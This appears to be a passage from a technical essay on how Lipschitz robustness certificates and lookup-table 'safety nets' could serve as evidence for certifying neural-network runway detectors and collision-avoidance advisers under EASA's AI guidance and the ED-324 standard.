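Issue 02 is guidance, and its successor is still a draft. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human present. The objectives on stability and robustness remain, with new numbers. Christensen and colleagues match LM-12 and LM-13 to SU-LM-12 and SU-LM-13, while IMP-09 and IMP-10 merge into SU-IMP-07.

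The rules will come from a separate process. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. Until then, a manufacturer cannot know exactly how the framework will apply to a landing system.

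The industry standard is ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE International. A joint committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities has worked on it since 2019. According to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the aim is to provide a means of compliance, a way for applicants to show that they meet the rules. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. By June 2026, slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of that year as the planned date.

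Two other documents often come up in this debate, but neither has regulatory force. One is ForMuLA, a joint study by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on formal methods for learning assurance. The other is a 2021 white paper by the DEEL programme's certification working group. A 2022 article on the process at the core of the new industry standard, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, compares the white paper with EASA's concept paper.

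A Lipschitz certificate would address the lack of robustness guarantees, which EASA has treated as a problem for years. NASA slides from 2021 listed it among EASA's challenges. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) put finding means of compliance for generalisation and robustness first among three main challenges. EASA has since published the final report of this two-year project, which was carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis.

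### Where a Lipschitz bound fits

A network's Lipschitz constant holds for every possible image, but each certified radius applies to only one, so the guarantee is still local, like those of other formal methods. LM-12 requires coverage of the whole operating domain, which the certified neighbourhoods of test images cannot fill. Two 1024 × 1024-pixel runway pictures that differ by an average of 10 grey levels per colour value are at least 70 apart in ℓ2 distance, which is hundreds of times the budgets that Massena and colleagues certified on images of this size.

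Random sampling can partly extend the guarantee to untested images. If an applicant draws 3,000 independent images from the operating domain and all of them have a certified radius of at least ε, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of images drawn this way do too. If the true share were lower, the chance of all 3,000 passing would be below 5%. Testing with added noise would support a similar claim, but only about random noise of the kind used.

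The guarantee fits IMP-06 most closely. The applicant first lists the properties that conversion to the aircraft's hardware should preserve. Each layer's Lipschitz constant is a natural candidate, because an engineer can recompute it from the exported weights and compare it with an agreed tolerance. If a conversion tool has damaged a layer, this check shows which one, whereas a conventional test would show only that some answers had changed.

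At this stage EASA allows optimisations that do not affect the network's behaviour. Its examples include fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd algorithms, which compute convolutions with fewer multiplications. Both change the rounding errors, so the engineer would have to calculate the certificate's rounding allowance for the arithmetic the aircraft uses.

The bound also holds after retraining. EASA lists the objectives that apply again when an approved function changes, for example when it moves to another airport, and these include LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09 and IMP-10. Retraining changes the margins, so the applicant has to compute the certified radii again. Massena and colleagues needed 0.1 seconds per image for pixel maps. At that rate, the 52,000 test images in LARD 2.0 would take about an hour and a half. Brückner's verifier took 405 seconds to check small brightness changes on an SSD. At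 that rate, the same images would take eight months on one machine. The two methods prove different things, but the difference in time matters to a manufacturer that expects several updates.

In flight, the software can compute the margin for every camera frame. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. A fall in the typical margin over several weeks could indicate a problem such as a dirty lens, although nobody has published a test of this on landing footage.

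For LM-04, a Lipschitz bound currently adds little. This objective concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate on known images and its error rate in operation. EASA gives a classical bound from learning theory:

gap < √((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training images, d measures the complexity of the model family (its VC dimension) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 57,000 training images, δ = 0.05 and d = 10,000, which is very low for a modern detector, the bound is 65 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful.

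A large test set gives a better bound on the error rate because this bound does not depend on the network's complexity. With 52,000 independent test images, a standard inequality puts the measured error rate within 0.6 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. But LARD 2.0 has many pictures of each runway. If errors cluster by runway, the effective sample size could be closer to 490, the approximate number of runways in the test half, and the uncertainty would rise to about 6 percentage points.

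The certificate also does not cover LM-11, which concerns how much the result of training varies with the data or the random starting weights. This variation is unknown for the runway detectors of Lébé and colleagues.

### The case against, and the replies

An ℓ2 budget does not describe glare, rain or a smear on the lens, which is a problem under LM-02 because EASA expects the disturbance level to represent the operating domain. ℓ2 length is arguably a reasonable measure of sensor noise, which LM-12 gives as an example, but noise of one grey level per value has a length of about 7 in a large runway image. Massena and colleagues certified pixel maps on images of that size only up to 0.17.

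Averaging the image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels before it enters the network would bring the noise within the range of existing certificates. Independent noise in each value would fall by a factor of 8 and the number of values by a factor of 64, so the length of the noise vector would fall from 7 to about 0.11. But the most distant runways in LARD 2.0 would then be only about 1 × 2 pixels. The designer would have to use a smaller operating domain, or rely on averaging only when the aircraft is closer.

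Neither a Lipschitz certificate nor a verifier can replace weather testing, because nobody has an exact mathematical description of every kind of fog or rain. LARD 2.0 restricts its operating domain to good weather, but bad weather would still need testing, since EASA also wants test cases from outside the domain. Bougacha and colleagues note that the flight simulators they added could generate bad-weather images.

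A certificate of stability, like any other evidence of stability, does not show that the network's output is correct. EASA has separate objectives for the network's performance on test data (LM-09) and for checking it against its requirements (LM-10). The limitation would be a serious objection only if an applicant offered the certificate as proof that the detector finds the right runway.

Lower accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the applicant has to include the test results in the safety assessment. But EASA allows developers to choose a simpler model with a somewhat higher error if it still meets the performance requirements, and the same reasoning could justify a constrained network. This argument looks easy to make for LipSSD, which lost almost no accuracy on undisturbed runway images, and harder for LipFCOS, which lost more but was more robust.

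None of the learning or implementation objectives in Issue 02 mentions a Lipschitz constant. An applicant could still use the method, because EASA sets objectives and allows applicants to replace its suggested means of compliance with others. The first applicant to use it would have to explain the mathematics to the authority and agree with it on what counts as an acceptable radius.

The most difficult objection for the developers is that a verifier can prove properties closer to what the aircraft needs. For example, it can check that the box still overlaps the runway by half when the exposure changes by 10%, which is close to a requirement that an engineer might write. The Lipschitz bound shows that the class scores change by no more than the ℓ2 length of the disturbance, which is further from such a requirement. The developers can reply that verifiers have handled realistic detectors only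 on small images and one image at a time. An applicant could use a verifier to check selected properties on sample images before approval, and use the Lipschitz bound for all test images and in flight.

### Who prefers which approach

EASA's objectives are neutral between building a Lipschitz bound into a network and verifying the network after training. Its examples of formal methods tend towards verification after training, but it does not compare the two. The published arguments for using Lipschitz-constrained networks as approval evidence come from the researchers who develop them, and there is no documented sign that certification engineers share their preference.

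Airbus and Thales are partners in ANITI's research chair on 1-Lipschitz networks, and Airbus researchers have also written verification tools. EUROCAE lists employees of both companies as the chairs of its working group on the new standard. This gives the people writing the standard easy access to the research, but it is not evidence that they want to require or favour either approach.

### Safety nets

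Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, propose a different way to build a guarantee into a system. They surround a network with a "safety net", a lookup table that overrides every answer known to be wrong. Their test case is a simplified collision-avoidance system, which tells a pilot whether to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes close:

1. Start from a complete table that gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs, such as distance and relative heading, on a fixed grid.
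2. Train small networks to reproduce this table.
3. Run the networks on every grid point, and store the correct advice for each point where they are wrong.
4. In flight, round the inputs to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the stored table, use the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network's answer.

The networks were right on 99.65% of grid points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. With the stored corrections, the two systems needed about 5 and 223 MiB, whereas a table alone needs at least 4 GiB for the full collision-avoidance system. The combined system always agrees with the original table on the grid. Even a poor network would be safe in this sense, because a larger table of corrections would make up for its errors.

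This guarantee is stronger evidence than a Lipschitz certificate because it concerns correct answers. Christensen and colleagues argue that it makes the generalisation gap in LM-04 zero and satisfies LM-10 by checking every valid input. They also list LM-12 and LM-13 as addressed, but this is less convincing because agreement with a table does not make the advice stable. If sensor noise moves an input across the midpoint between two grid points, the advice can change abruptly. The guarantee also does not establish whether the nearest grid point is a good substitute for the true position.

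A Lipschitz bound could help with part of this problem. Suppose three inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, lie on a grid with steps of 0.025. Every input is then within about 0.022 of the nearest grid point. If a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin above √2 × 0.022, or about 0.031, at a grid point, its advice is the same throughout the surrounding cell, so the software would not need to round inputs there. Cells with smaller margins could go into the lookup table. Christensen and colleagues leave guarantees between grid points to future work and do not use Lipschitz networks.

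A safety net cannot be transferred to runway images. The number of possible 8-bit colour images of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about 7.6 million digits, so no program can check them all, and no table gives the correct box for each one. A runway system could reject frames with small certified radii. Like a safety net, this would stop it from using some of the network's answers, but it would have no correct answers to replace them with and would still accept wrong answers that have large certified radii.

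### An assurance case for a runway detector

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from one main claim, divides this into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work that built such an argument for a collision-avoidance system with a safety net, using a framework from the committee behind ED-324. Nobody has published one for a Lipschitz-constrained runway detector. A simple version might look like this:

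| Claim | Main evidence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The operating domain matches the intended landings | Limits on position, attitude, runways and weather | LARD 2.0 defines one for good weather |
| The images represent that domain | Coverage analysis and real test images | LARD 2.0 is synthetic |
| The detector is accurate enough | Independent tests against a performance requirement | Benchmark scores only |
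| Small disturbances cannot change the result | Robustness certificate | None for Lipschitz-constrained runway detectors |
| Bad weather and unfamiliar scenes do not cause unsafe results | Tests and monitoring in flight | Untested for these detectors |
| The aircraft's computer preserves the checked properties | Recomputed layer bounds, rounding allowance and tests | Methods exist for parts of the network |
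| A wrong or missing box does not endanger the aircraft | Safety analysis of the whole system | Depends on the aircraft |

The certificate would support the fourth claim, and the layer bounds would support the sixth. To argue the fourth claim, engineers would need to measure the camera's noise to choose ε, establish the Lipschitz constant of the exported network, and compute the certified radii of the test images. They would then use statistics to extend the result to the operating domain.

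They would also have to decide what the system does when a frame's radius is too small. It could ignore the frame and wait for the next one. Consecutive frames look almost alike, so rejections would probably come in runs. Ten in a row would be extremely unlikely if 1% of frames were rejected independently, but could be more common with runs. Engineers would need to measure the length of these runs on complete approaches. LARD 2.0 does not allow this because its images come from separate, randomly chosen camera positions, although its image generator also accepts recorded flight paths.

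There is still no certificate for bounding boxes. One workaround is to use a segmentation network in the first stage and draw the box around the pixels it labels as runway. Massena and colleagues' method could certify those pixel labels, though it would probably give distant runways little protection.

Most of the work would go into the other claims. The operating domain in LARD 2.0 limits the aircraft's distance, its sideways and vertical angles to the runway, and its pitch, roll and yaw. EASA suggests dividing such a domain into cells and counting the images in each. Ten intervals for each of these six quantities would give a million cells, far more than the dataset has images. In LM-16, its completeness check for the trained model, EASA asks only for coverage of all pairs of parameters. Six quantities form 15 pairs with 100 cells each, or 1,500 cells. Each of the 52,000 test images would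 count once for every pair, so the cells would hold about 500 images on average, although some combinations may be rare.

The lack of real images would be harder to fix. EASA says the test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic images added where appropriate, such as for conditions beyond normal flight limits. Testing a detector only on LARD 2.0 would reverse that balance. The real landing footage in the first version of LARD could help, but it contains only about 1,800 images, and frames from the same landing are not independent.

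DEEL has tools that could help provide some of the remaining evidence. IRT Saint Exupéry lists Puncc, a library for conformal prediction, and Oodeel, which detects images unlike those used in training. Conformal prediction could support the claim about accuracy, as Zouzou and colleagues showed for bounding boxes around runways. Oodeel might help reject unfamiliar scenes, although it was written for image classifiers.

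For the last claim, which concerns the whole aircraft, engineers would have to show that another source, such as the pilot or radio guidance, can reveal a missed runway early enough for the aircraft to abandon the approach. This is necessary because the certified radius may not indicate a failure if the detector misses the runway and small changes to the image don't alter that result.
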